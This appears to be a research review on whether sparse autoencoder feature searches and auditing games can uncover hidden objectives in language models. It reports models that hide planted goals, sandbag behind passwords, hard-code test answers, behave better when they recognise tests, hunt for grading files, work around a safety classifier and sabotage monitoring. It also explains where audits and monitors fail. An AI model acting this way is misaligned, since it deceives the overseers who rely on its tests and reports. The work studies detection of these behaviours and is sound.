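| Decoding the coin's side from f | works | works | works |
| Coin on the right, nothing changed | right | left | right |
| Coin moved to the left | left | right | right |
| Coin on the right, f ablated to 0 | left | right | right |
| Coin on the left, f steered up to 1 | right | left | right |

Decoding can't distinguish the three agents, because the feature has the same label and activity in all of them. Each of the last three tests separates them, provided the researcher compares each agent's move with its move when nothing has changed. The seeker and the avoider both change direction under ablation, so a researcher who records only that behaviour changed would group them together.

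If the coin is always on the right, as in CoinRun's training levels, f is always 1 and the seeker and the runner both have a score of 1. Any statistic calculated from their features and outputs is the same for both, but ablating f changes the seeker's score by −2 and the runner's by 0. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that data on how a feature varies with behaviour can't determine the effect of pushing activations in a direction in which they never naturally vary.

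The gradient can supply the missing information because it comes from the network's weights. The slope of s with respect to f is 2 for the seeker, −2 for the avoider and 0 for the runner. In tests on GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, Guo and colleagues found that gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's output in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. In one example, Gemma completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that ranked first by a statistical measure barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

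Templeton and colleagues saw something similar when Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten features whose ablation had the largest effect, eight were among the ten with the highest attribution, but only three were among the ten most active. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

Ablation can still mislead in two ways. First, researchers often set a feature to its average instead of to zero. If the coin was always on the right, the average of f is 1, and setting f to 1 changes nothing in any of the three agents, so the seeker would appear to ignore the coin. Second, the seeker might have another coin detector g and use whichever is stronger, giving s = 2·max(f, g) − 1. Ablating f alone then leaves the seeker's score at 1. Steering f with the coin on the left would still show that the seeker uses f.

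Moving the coin avoids both problems and doesn't require a dictionary. But a feature list can help a searcher decide what to move, for example by including features for coins, walls and enemies. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) combines the two approaches by editing road scenes in ways that should make a car stop, measuring how each feature responds, and then amplifying the same features directly. Amplifying the features that responded to the edits also tended to change the planned braking in the expected direction.

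Even a feature that passes every test in the table may not represent a goal. When a researcher steers the seeker's f up to 1 while the coin is on the left, the agent goes right, where there is no coin. It is still seeking coins, but the intervention has given it a false reading of where the coin is. Whether an agent is a seeker or an avoider depends on the weight that multiplies f, which is 2 in the seeker and −2 in the avoider. A dictionary trained on activations wouldn't list that weight. The search would find the goal only if the network also computed something like "go to the coin" and stored it in its activations.

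Claude's code-error feature probably represents a perception of this sort, since raising it made the model respond as though a correct program contained a bug. Other features control style. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, which could look like more careful reasoning. The toxic persona and provocative features change much more than one word, but they too could control a style of speaking that comes with bad advice.

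If steering a feature makes an agent head for a different object, a researcher can check whether that object is now its goal by blocking the direct path. An agent with that goal should find another way to the object, while one that now just tends to turn left will keep turning left. The Heist agent came close to passing this test because it could still navigate the maze after researchers changed its target, but they changed it by shifting a whole layer rather than steering a feature for one object.

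## How often searchers recover an objective planted by someone else

Steering and ablation show only what one feature does, so researchers measure how often a whole search finds the right answer by playing blind auditing games with planted objectives. One team (the red team) trains an objective into a model and checks that the model acts on it. Usually it also trains the model not to admit to the objective, since the searchers could otherwise ask. The searchers (the blue team) get the model, some tools and a time limit, and have to work out the objective. A referee then compares their report with the planted objective.

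The game can also measure how much a tool helps. If blue teams succeed 30% of the time without an SAE and 45% of the time with one, the SAE adds 15 percentage points. This is a stricter test than checking whether the SAE contains the right feature, because the searchers also have to notice that feature among thousands of others and draw the right conclusion.

### Human teams and automated investigators

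Anthropic researchers asked four human teams to find an objective planted in a model. The objective was reward hacking, and the model had learned to keep it secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams detected it. This is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If every team had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval for that chance would be about 19% to 99%.

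The count also can't show how much an SAE helped. Measuring that would take many teams of equal skill, some with the SAE and some without, and nobody can play the same game twice because the first attempt reveals the answer. Anthropic adds that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

In 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with language models. An investigator agent chats with the target model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools, and each run starts with no memory of earlier ones. On the same challenge the human teams had faced, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of runs under what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

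Repeated attempts would help even if the agents shared nothing. If each run succeeds 13% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Since Anthropic pooled many runs and reached 42%, the runs probably tended to fail in the same way, or the pooling step lost some correct findings.

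Anthropic cautions that it used the same game to develop and test the agent, so the agent may do worse than these rates on other models. The agent also failed in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps it may not help people as much.

### What the SAE contributed

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training examples by meaning, were key to winning this game. Marks (2025), who worked on the agents, writes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that these tools raised the agent's success rate the most. He says this may be the strongest evidence so far that interpretability has become more useful for alignment.

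How much credit the SAE deserves depends on how the red team built the target, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes. The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose pretraining data included made-up documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others are harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The red team then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor must discover that the model is exploiting errors it knows reward models make, and not just notice a preference such as the one for chocolate.

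Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study, which reveal the answer.

One explanation is that the SAE served as an indirect way to search the training data. A dictionary trained on thousands of documents about flaws in reward models will probably include a feature for that subject, and the passages that activate it most will be the documents themselves. An agent that reads those passages is reading the material the red team used to plant the objective. This is a legitimate method for a developer auditing its own model, since the developer has the training data. But an unintended goal is unlikely to come with documents that describe it, a limitation Marks also notes for this target.

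Another explanation is that the dictionary missed a concept that was rare or absent in its training data, as SAEs missed rare features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran the game again with a different investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an SAE trained on generic data. The SAE didn't reliably improve the investigator's success rate with any combination of tools they tested. The investigator agents reported that the SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. A searcher could have confirmed each of these features by steering without learning the model's objective.

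The researchers were mainly testing a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool could identify the objective without access to the target's training data. For example, an agent would prompt the model for a recipe, see chocolate in it, and find "known reward model biases" mentioned in the descriptions of the model's activations.

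The comparison slightly favours the newer tool, because the researchers built it from a copy of the target model, which had already learned about the Oxford study. The SAE did not have this advantage. The descriptions can also get details wrong, so the researchers trust themes that recur over several tokens more than single claims.

Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages of training, so those with the later data mostly searched that. Agents limited to the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once.

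An SAE made for a different model can still contain a relevant feature. Anthropic released an open replication of the target based on Llama 3.3 70B and examined it with an SAE for the original Llama. One feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the replication exploited reward-model biases. Anthropic didn't run an auditing game with this model and says it is unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team discover the goal.

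### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

One target isn't enough to tell whether a tool works in general, and good targets take a lot of work to build. Marks estimates that the first one took 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months. The AuditBench collection has 56 targets, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

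Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models each of the 14 behaviours with 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They taught others with 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method used only rewritten answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, while the stricter one, called KTO, also penalised the original confessions. Combining the teaching methods with the methods for preventing confession gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

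Sheshadri and colleagues report that training against confession with KTO cut the confession rate from about 51% of test prompts to about 2% in models taught from documents, and from about 9% to about 1% in models taught from conversations.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always set the target's instructions and chat with it, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It had to submit ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and a run succeeded if at least one guess was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations, for a total of 11,648 runs.

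Most of the tools that worked well relied on prompts. Prefilling makes the model start its answer with words the investigator chooses. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation. In the batch versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
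|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% |

The SAE and the logit lens helped little on any of the four types of model. The logit lens reads a middle layer's activation as if it were a prediction of the next token.

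The best result, 58.0% for text completion in batches, depended heavily on how the models were taught. The tool succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-taught models that had the milder silencing and 82.6% with those that had KTO. Since all four types have the same number of models, it must have averaged only about 31% on models taught from conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, so the tool was partly recovering the training data, as the SAE may also have done in the 2025 game.

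The five tools that read or change activations also did best on the easiest models. They were the SAE, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On document-taught models with the milder silencing, the tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on conversation-taught models with the same silencing. On models with KTO, they did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 points on document-taught models and 3.8 points on conversation-taught ones.

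People often justify searching activations by pointing to models that are good at hiding things. In AuditBench, however, these tools were less useful on models trained more strongly not to confess. The KTO models had learned only not to talk about their behaviour, so the result might be different for a model that hid its aims for reasons of its own.

### How the SAE tool chose its features

An SAE tool involves many choices, and the result might have been better with different ones. Sheshadri and colleagues used a public dictionary from the interpretability company Goodfire, which had trained it on the original Llama 3.3 70B and labelled its features. The tool worked as follows:

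1. Run the target model on 50 fixed, generic prompts for investigating a model, and save the activations of layer 50.
2. At each token, keep the 50 features with the highest strength.
3. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 read the labels and discard features about syntax or other low-level details.
4. Have it score how well the features at each token fit a common theme, and discard tokens that score below 0.4.

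The investigator received the remaining list but couldn't choose the prompts, so it couldn't test a suspicion by checking which features were active on a prompt chosen for that purpose.

Ranking by strength can also hide what training changed. Suppose a feature for AI regulation had a strength of 0 in the original Llama and 2 in the target, while 50 other features have a strength of 3 or more in both. The tool would drop the regulation feature at step 2, but subtracting the original model's strengths, as in model comparison, would put it first. The researchers could have ranked features this way because they had the original Llama and a dictionary that fits it.

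The theme filter has a similar weakness. It removes noise, but it would presumably also remove a token at which one revealing feature is active among others on unrelated subjects. The search will also miss any feature that is active only in circumstances the 50 prompts don't create. One group of models gave only positive feedback to users from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped find this, probably because generic prompts don't mention Anthropic. User sampling in batches revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-taught model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-taught one, both with the milder silencing. The models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how they treated such users.

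### One success and one missed clue

The SAE's clearest success involved a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's feature list included features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the model showed its bias.

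Luck would produce a gap that large in the SAE's favour less than 1% of the time on any one model. Across 56 models, however, it could produce at least one such gap up to about a third of the time, and the researchers chose this case as an illustration. The investigator's use of the features makes luck an unlikely explanation, but Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools and set the 0.4 threshold on 12 of the 56 models, including this one. The tool's best result therefore comes from a model used to tune it. The investigator also did better on the same model with other tools, finding the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion in batches.

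The opposite happened with a model that hard-coded the answers to tests. When a programming problem was impossible, it wrote code that returned the expected outputs for the test cases and presented this as a full solution. The SAE tool found a closely related feature, labelled as input and output formats in competitive programming. The investigators saw it but then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and didn't test whether the model cheated on impossible problems.

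Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. When they scored each tool's output without an investigator, they found that tools could reveal good evidence without improving the investigator's results. Investigators also failed to use evidence about behaviour. Petri's summaries directly described one model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigators took this for flattery.

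The programming feature was a weaker clue than it seems in hindsight, because it represents a topic and would be active on programming questions in many models with no hidden behaviour. A feature for cheating on tests would have been much more informative, but the dictionary came from the original Llama, so it could only describe the new behaviour using concepts the original model already had. An investigator who reads "competitive programming" still has to think of hard-coding. Marks observes that nearly all the work of an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis. Testing for sabotage, for instance, is fairly easy once an auditor suspects it.

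A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. There is little evidence on this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a stronger investigator, and their SAE didn't reliably help it either, but the SAE seems to have lacked the crucial feature.

### The sandbagging audit

AuditBench doesn't test for false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behavior. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a blue team to decide which of five models were sandbagging, meaning concealing their abilities during a test, and on which tasks. Some of the five were not sandbagging, so the game also tested for false alarms.

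The red team had trained two of the five models to underperform. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much smaller Llama model unless its input began with a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. Two-space indentation was the password that restored its full performance. The red team also gave some models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives or suddenly switching languages, which kept the blue team from winning just by noticing that a model had gone through extra training.

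In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and worked mostly by reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

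In the first phase, probes for deception correctly pointed to one of the guilty models on many tasks, and the blue team would have made somewhat better predictions by relying on them. The team didn't trust the probes enough, partly because the distracting habits also set them off. As with the programming feature in AuditBench, the searchers had evidence from inside the model, but it didn't change their conclusion.

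The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game. The researchers tried them afterward, when they knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues list SAEs among the methods that then showed promise, but they found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with them, and they warn that success in hindsight proves little. Someone who already knows that Cedar is sandbagging can look through its features for ones that fit. The blue team would have had to pick out those features without knowing which model to suspect, and would probably have found suspicious features in models that weren't sandbagging too. So this audit doesn't provide a success rate for SAEs.

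*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes another game that included innocent models. A human working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 attempts. But these saboteurs hadn't learned to conceal what they were doing, and the contrast with Cedar suggests that much of the difficulty comes from concealment.

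### How far these rates carry over to real models

The planted models may be too easy a test in one respect, because red teams usually insert an objective with narrow fine-tuning, which probably leaves traces that are easier to find than those of long and varied training. The regulation features that led to the SAE's best result may be such traces, since they were active even on generic prompts.

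In another respect, the games probably make SAEs look less useful than they could be. Sheshadri and colleagues used one existing dictionary for all 56 models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained theirs on generic data. Training a new dictionary for each model, on its own activations over conversations like those in which the objective matters, would give a better chance of capturing the objective. Nobody has yet measured how much this would help across many targets, and in the one game where a tailored dictionary did help, its training data stated the answer.

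People also plant objectives that are easy to put into words. Each of the 14 in AuditBench fits on one line, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and a referee can check a guess against that line. Feature labels are short phrases too, so searching by label suits these goals. Training can also produce behaviour that is easy to describe, such as the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, but the Diplomacy agent's duplicate diary entries are odd enough that nobody would think to plant them.

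The scoring can count a real discovery as a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing bad habits before planting new ones, so an investigator that found and reported an existing one would get no credit, although in a real audit this might be the most valuable result.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, says in a comment on Marks's post that testing behaviour works very well in these games because current models are bad at keeping secrets. He doesn't expect it to work on the systems that worry him most. If he is right, SAEs and other methods that now look weak next to good prompting could matter more later. The KTO results are a reason to doubt this, since searching activations became less useful there too.

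Marks suggests adding targets whose problems nobody planted and that came to light only after release, such as reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 or flattery in a GPT-4o version that its developer withdrew. An agent given no information about these problems could search for them, and researchers could score it against what users had found. This would be closer to a real search than a test with planted objectives, but it would still only measure whether an agent can find problems that people have already noticed.

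## Has a search ever found an objective nobody expected?

None of the best-documented searches has found an objective nobody expected. Some found an unexpected cause for a behaviour people already knew about, and others found odd habits or single incidents that deserved a closer look. Much of the relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's system cards, which report findings from SAE features in several of its recent models.

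### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the fake scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot of the model saved partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots, then ranked its features by how much their average activity had risen between an early snapshot and the final model.

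They ranked the features separately for each of several sets of prompts. One set, the "synthetic honeypots", contained artificial scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting incriminating files before a compliance scan. A feature for fake or suspicious content grew most on these prompts. It also ranked first on a test of research sabotage, third on one about financial crimes and fifth on one about blackmail. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and writing about AI safety also reached the top ten on some of these tests. Features barely changed on ordinary documents, and the biggest changes on ordinary chat questions were in features for conversation formatting.

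The rest of the honeypot top ten included features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript code. Anthropic staff had written the labels for the fake-content features by hand, while an automated pipeline produced most other labels. The pattern might have been harder to see with only automatic labels.

Anthropic already had a reason to look for signs that the model recognised tests. As training went on, the model said increasingly often that a scenario looked like a test, and on the honeypots it did so over 80% of the time. The honeypot ranking of features used only the prompts, so the features' increase couldn't have come from the model reading its own remarks about a test. The model might therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

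To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, including the four that had grown during training. The other four were differences between the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Without steering, the model did nothing misaligned on 100 honeypots. Steering away from any of the 14 made it mention tests less often, and for some directions it also led to misaligned actions, in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Ten random features of the same size had less effect on mentions of tests and caused no misaligned actions. The comparison is fairly even, since 14 directions have only slightly more chances than ten to produce a large effect by luck.

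The effect of steering depended on the test. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, steering produced misaligned actions in one or a few cases, and on the financial-crimes test it produced none. In the unsteered model, natural variation in the features' activity explained only a small part of the variation in behaviour. Anthropic measured this on an earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests so often that too few cases without a mention remained.

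The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with leading scenarios, and didn't pursue aims of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. The features therefore reveal a disposition to behave better when a scenario looks fake. This matters to anyone relying on safety tests, but it isn't a hidden goal. Anthropic also found no features for deception or secrecy in its ranking of changed features, although it warns that the experiments are "far from airtight".

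A method that needs no dictionary found much of the same thing. Logit diff amplification exaggerates whatever has changed between two models by adjusting the score that the newer model gives each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose the only two options are "test" and "report". The old model scores them 1 and 4, and the new model scores them 2 and 4, so the chance of "test" is 4.7% in the old model and 11.9% in the new one. Amplifying the difference with α = 1 gives "test" a score of 2 + (2 − 1) = 3, which raises its chance to 26.9%. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, the model mentioned tests more often and often sooner. The researchers also steered with directions from the simple prompt differences, and one of these was among the two directions that most clearly increased several kinds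 of bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

The confirmation came from Anthropic's own experiments. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a related question and found that the model was not especially good at recognising tests when asked, compared with earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably recognise tests early in post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent.

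### Features as alarms during training

In that search, a behaviour prompted most of the investigation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a system in which feature activity prompts the investigation instead. Anthropic chose concepts in advance, including reward hacking, deception and distress, and used contrasting examples to find SAE features for each. It then sampled transcripts from reinforcement learning and flagged any in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set.

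Such a threshold flags many ordinary transcripts. If researchers monitored 50 unrelated features, the chance of at least one flagging an ordinary transcript would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Anthropic therefore had Claude group the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature was active for a harmless reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

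In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to how its work would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria. In another, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while the model used an application finder to run commands that its tools didn't provide. In the third, a feature for guilt and shame was active when the model emptied some files it couldn't delete, because a bug had left the deletion tool out of the training scenario. Anthropic worried that rewarding this episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions, since the feature suggested that the model represented the action as wrong.

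These are the clearest cases of a feature drawing attention to an incident before a person did. But the concepts came from a list, so Anthropic was already looking for this sort of behaviour. The model's search for grading files shows how it approached one task, but not that it pursues high grades in general. Anthropic doesn't report steering or ablating the features in these three episodes, or comparing the system with a language model that read the same transcripts. A language model could probably have spotted the search for grading files, though it might have missed the guilt.

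Another episode shows why alarming feature labels need careful interpretation. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active as it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of these. A separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model was getting around a check, not that it believed this was wrong.

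Steering doesn't always settle such questions either. Anthropic found that steering with features for breaking rules made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, apparently because it made the model more aware that it was about to break a rule. A searcher who tested such a feature in only one context could misjudge its effect.

### A search that found little

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a feature comparison with no particularly worrying result, which is rarer. Researchers compared several snapshots of the model from post-training and examined the features that had changed most. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of whether the model flatters users. Features for AI in science fiction became less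 active on tests of misaligned behaviour, which suggests the model associated those scenarios with fiction less than before.

A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became much more active across a wide range of tests, with no obvious link to an intended improvement. Anthropic didn't explain the change. In a separate behavioural audit, Opus 4.6 scored lower on spiritual behaviour than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. The results don't contradict each other, because the feature comparison was between snapshots of the same model and the audit comparison was between two models. Without steering the feature, nobody can tell whether it affects what the model does, and it may reflect only a change in wording or subject matter.

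During training, the same model sometimes showed what the card calls "answer thrashing". In one example, it repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 cm² and then wrote 48, growing more agitated each time. Features for panic and for mistyping were active in many such transcripts. The cause was often a wrong answer key, and in this example training had rewarded 48. When Anthropic traced which features had contributed to the answer, it found one for saying "48" that was already active as the model read the problem.

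This is nearly the reverse of CoinRun, where the reward was correct but the agent learned something else. Here the model partly learned to satisfy a wrong reward. But a person reviewing training data had noticed the thrashing, and the conflict was obvious in the text. The panic feature did show how common the pattern might be, since it was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of training episodes, including long ones with no visible distress.

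### The strongest cases side by side

The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o belongs with these cases because the researchers who found it didn't expect a persona to explain why training on bad car advice made a model malicious. Simpler methods also pointed to parts of the explanation. Wang and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, to give bad answers and found that its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona". They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who subtracted average activations to find a direction that controls the same kind of misalignment, without using a sparse autoencoder.

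The Diplomacy agent provides the nearest thing to an unforeseen finding, the duplicate diary entries that it wrote although they earned no reward.

| Finding | What the search compared or read | Behaviour known beforehand? | Kind of finding | Did a cheaper method find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-content features, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two training snapshots | Yes, the model increasingly mentioned tests | Disposition | Largely, by amplifying output differences |
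| Manipulation feature, Claude Mythos Preview | Training transcripts | The type of behaviour, but apparently not the incident | Disposition at most | No comparison reported |
| Guilt feature, Claude Mythos Preview | Training transcripts | Apparently not | Artefact of a faulty training scenario | No comparison reported |
| Spiritual-content feature, Claude Opus 4.6 | Several training snapshots | Anthropic already measured spiritual behaviour | Unexplained, perhaps style | No, an audit found less such behaviour than in Opus 4.5 |
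| Panic and "48" features, Claude Opus 4.6 | Training transcripts | Yes | Data artefact | Yes, reading the transcripts |
| Toxic persona feature, GPT-4o | Models before and after fine-tuning | Yes, but the cause was a surprise | Disposition | Partly, from written reasoning and average activations |
| Duplicate diary entries, Diplomacy agent | Game transcripts across training | No | Habit, cause untested | A text search confirmed it afterwards |

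The two findings with the best causal evidence, the fake-content features and the toxic persona, both concern behaviour that people already knew about. The diary entries were new to the researchers, but writing an entry twice may be just a habit rather than an objective.

Reading outputs has also revealed unforeseen behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran their misalignment test, a set of 44 prompts with an automatic grader, on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. About half of its misaligned answers, which made up 7% of the total, recommended suicide to people who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. This behaviour was new to the researchers and at least as unexpected as anything in the table. It is evidence that training can produce serious behaviour that developers haven't anticipated, and that they don't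 always need to look inside the model to find it.

### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

The seven findings don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many searches people have run. Searches that find nothing are hard to publish and easily forgotten. Suppose researchers ran 100 searches and ten revealed an unforeseen goal. If they published all ten successes but only ten of the 90 failures, readers would see a success rate of 50% instead of the true 10%. The Opus 4.6 comparison is useful partly because Anthropic published it even though it found no cause for concern.

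It isn't clear what should count as one search. The Sonnet 4.5 audit ranked features separately on several sets of prompts and then investigated one pattern in depth. That could count as one search or half a dozen, and the choice would change any estimate of how often searches find unexpected objectives.

People also usually decide that a finding was unexpected after they have seen it. Almost any finding can be described as a version of something familiar. The duplicate diary entries could be reward hacking that spread to a new action, and the Sonnet 4.5 result could be an example of evaluation awareness, which Anthropic was already studying. A striking feature label can just as easily make an ordinary behaviour look like a discovery. Researchers could reduce both problems by listing the goals they suspect before they start, and by having someone who hasn't seen the results judge whether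 a finding is on the list. None of the studies in the table describes doing this.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows which models have a hidden goal. In an auditing game the red team knows the answer, but when a search of a real model finds nothing, either the model had no hidden goal or the search missed it. If p is the share of models with such a goal and s is the chance that a search finds one when it exists, the chance that a search succeeds is

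r = p × s

Counting successes and failures can at best estimate r. It can't separate a rare problem from a poor method.

### What ten failures would mean

A run of failures can still put a limit on r. If ten independent searches all found nothing, the chance of that result is (1 − r)¹⁰. The highest rate that this result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes it happen 5% of the time:

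(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So after ten failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. Researchers would need 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

Even 26% is too low a limit if the searches aren't independent. Successive models from one developer share training methods and much of their data, and the researchers may use similar dictionaries and the same test prompts each time. A weakness that makes one search fail would make the others fail too. If ten related searches provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the limit would rise to 63%.

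The limit is also weak evidence about how well the method works. If half of all models had hidden goals, then r = 0.5 × s, and a limit of 26% on r would mean that searches find at most about 52% of the goals that exist. But if only one model in ten had a hidden goal, even a perfect search would succeed 10% of the time, which is well within the limit. Ten failures would then rule out neither a perfect search nor one that never works.

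### An untested method, or few goals to find?

Arguably, nobody has yet tested feature searches on the problem that matters most, which is finding an objective nobody expected. The searches that worked best had help, either from prompts that brought out a known behaviour or from a list of concepts to look for. With planted objectives, an SAE has usually added little unless its training data contained the answer. Wang and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can detect problems before they appear. Their ranking worked fairly well without the test that elicited the misbehaviour, but they don't know how well a search could then work out which features cause misbehaviour that nobody has identified. They ask others to study whether interpretability can help discover unforeseen misbehaviour.

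A search might also find part of a hidden goal without anyone recognising it. Nobody has explained the change in the spiritual-content feature, for example, though it looks harmless. A reader looking for words such as "deception" could easily miss a goal that appeared in a feature list as an odd mixture of topics.

Alternatively, there may have been few hidden goals to find. A language model can behave badly because it follows harmful instructions, imitates a character or exploits a poorly designed reward, and none of these requires a stable goal of its own. Most of the bad behaviour in the system cards fits this description. Mythos Preview's destructive actions, for example, mostly came from the model pushing past obstacles to finish a user's task. In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code and falsifying labels for AI monitoring.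 Bad behaviour therefore isn't rare, but it doesn't by itself show that a model has a hidden objective.

Much of the evidence that current models lack hidden goals comes from behavioural tests, and the Sonnet 4.5 search found that a model can recognise those tests and behave better because of it. Anthropic partly addressed this concern by steering Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its recognition of tests, and the model still behaved no worse than Anthropic's earlier models. But steering may not remove that recognition completely. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 in the same way during a blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning tests, but a tool that reads activations still found signs of test awareness in many transcripts. A model that concealed a goal only when it thought it was being tested could therefore pass these tests even under steering.
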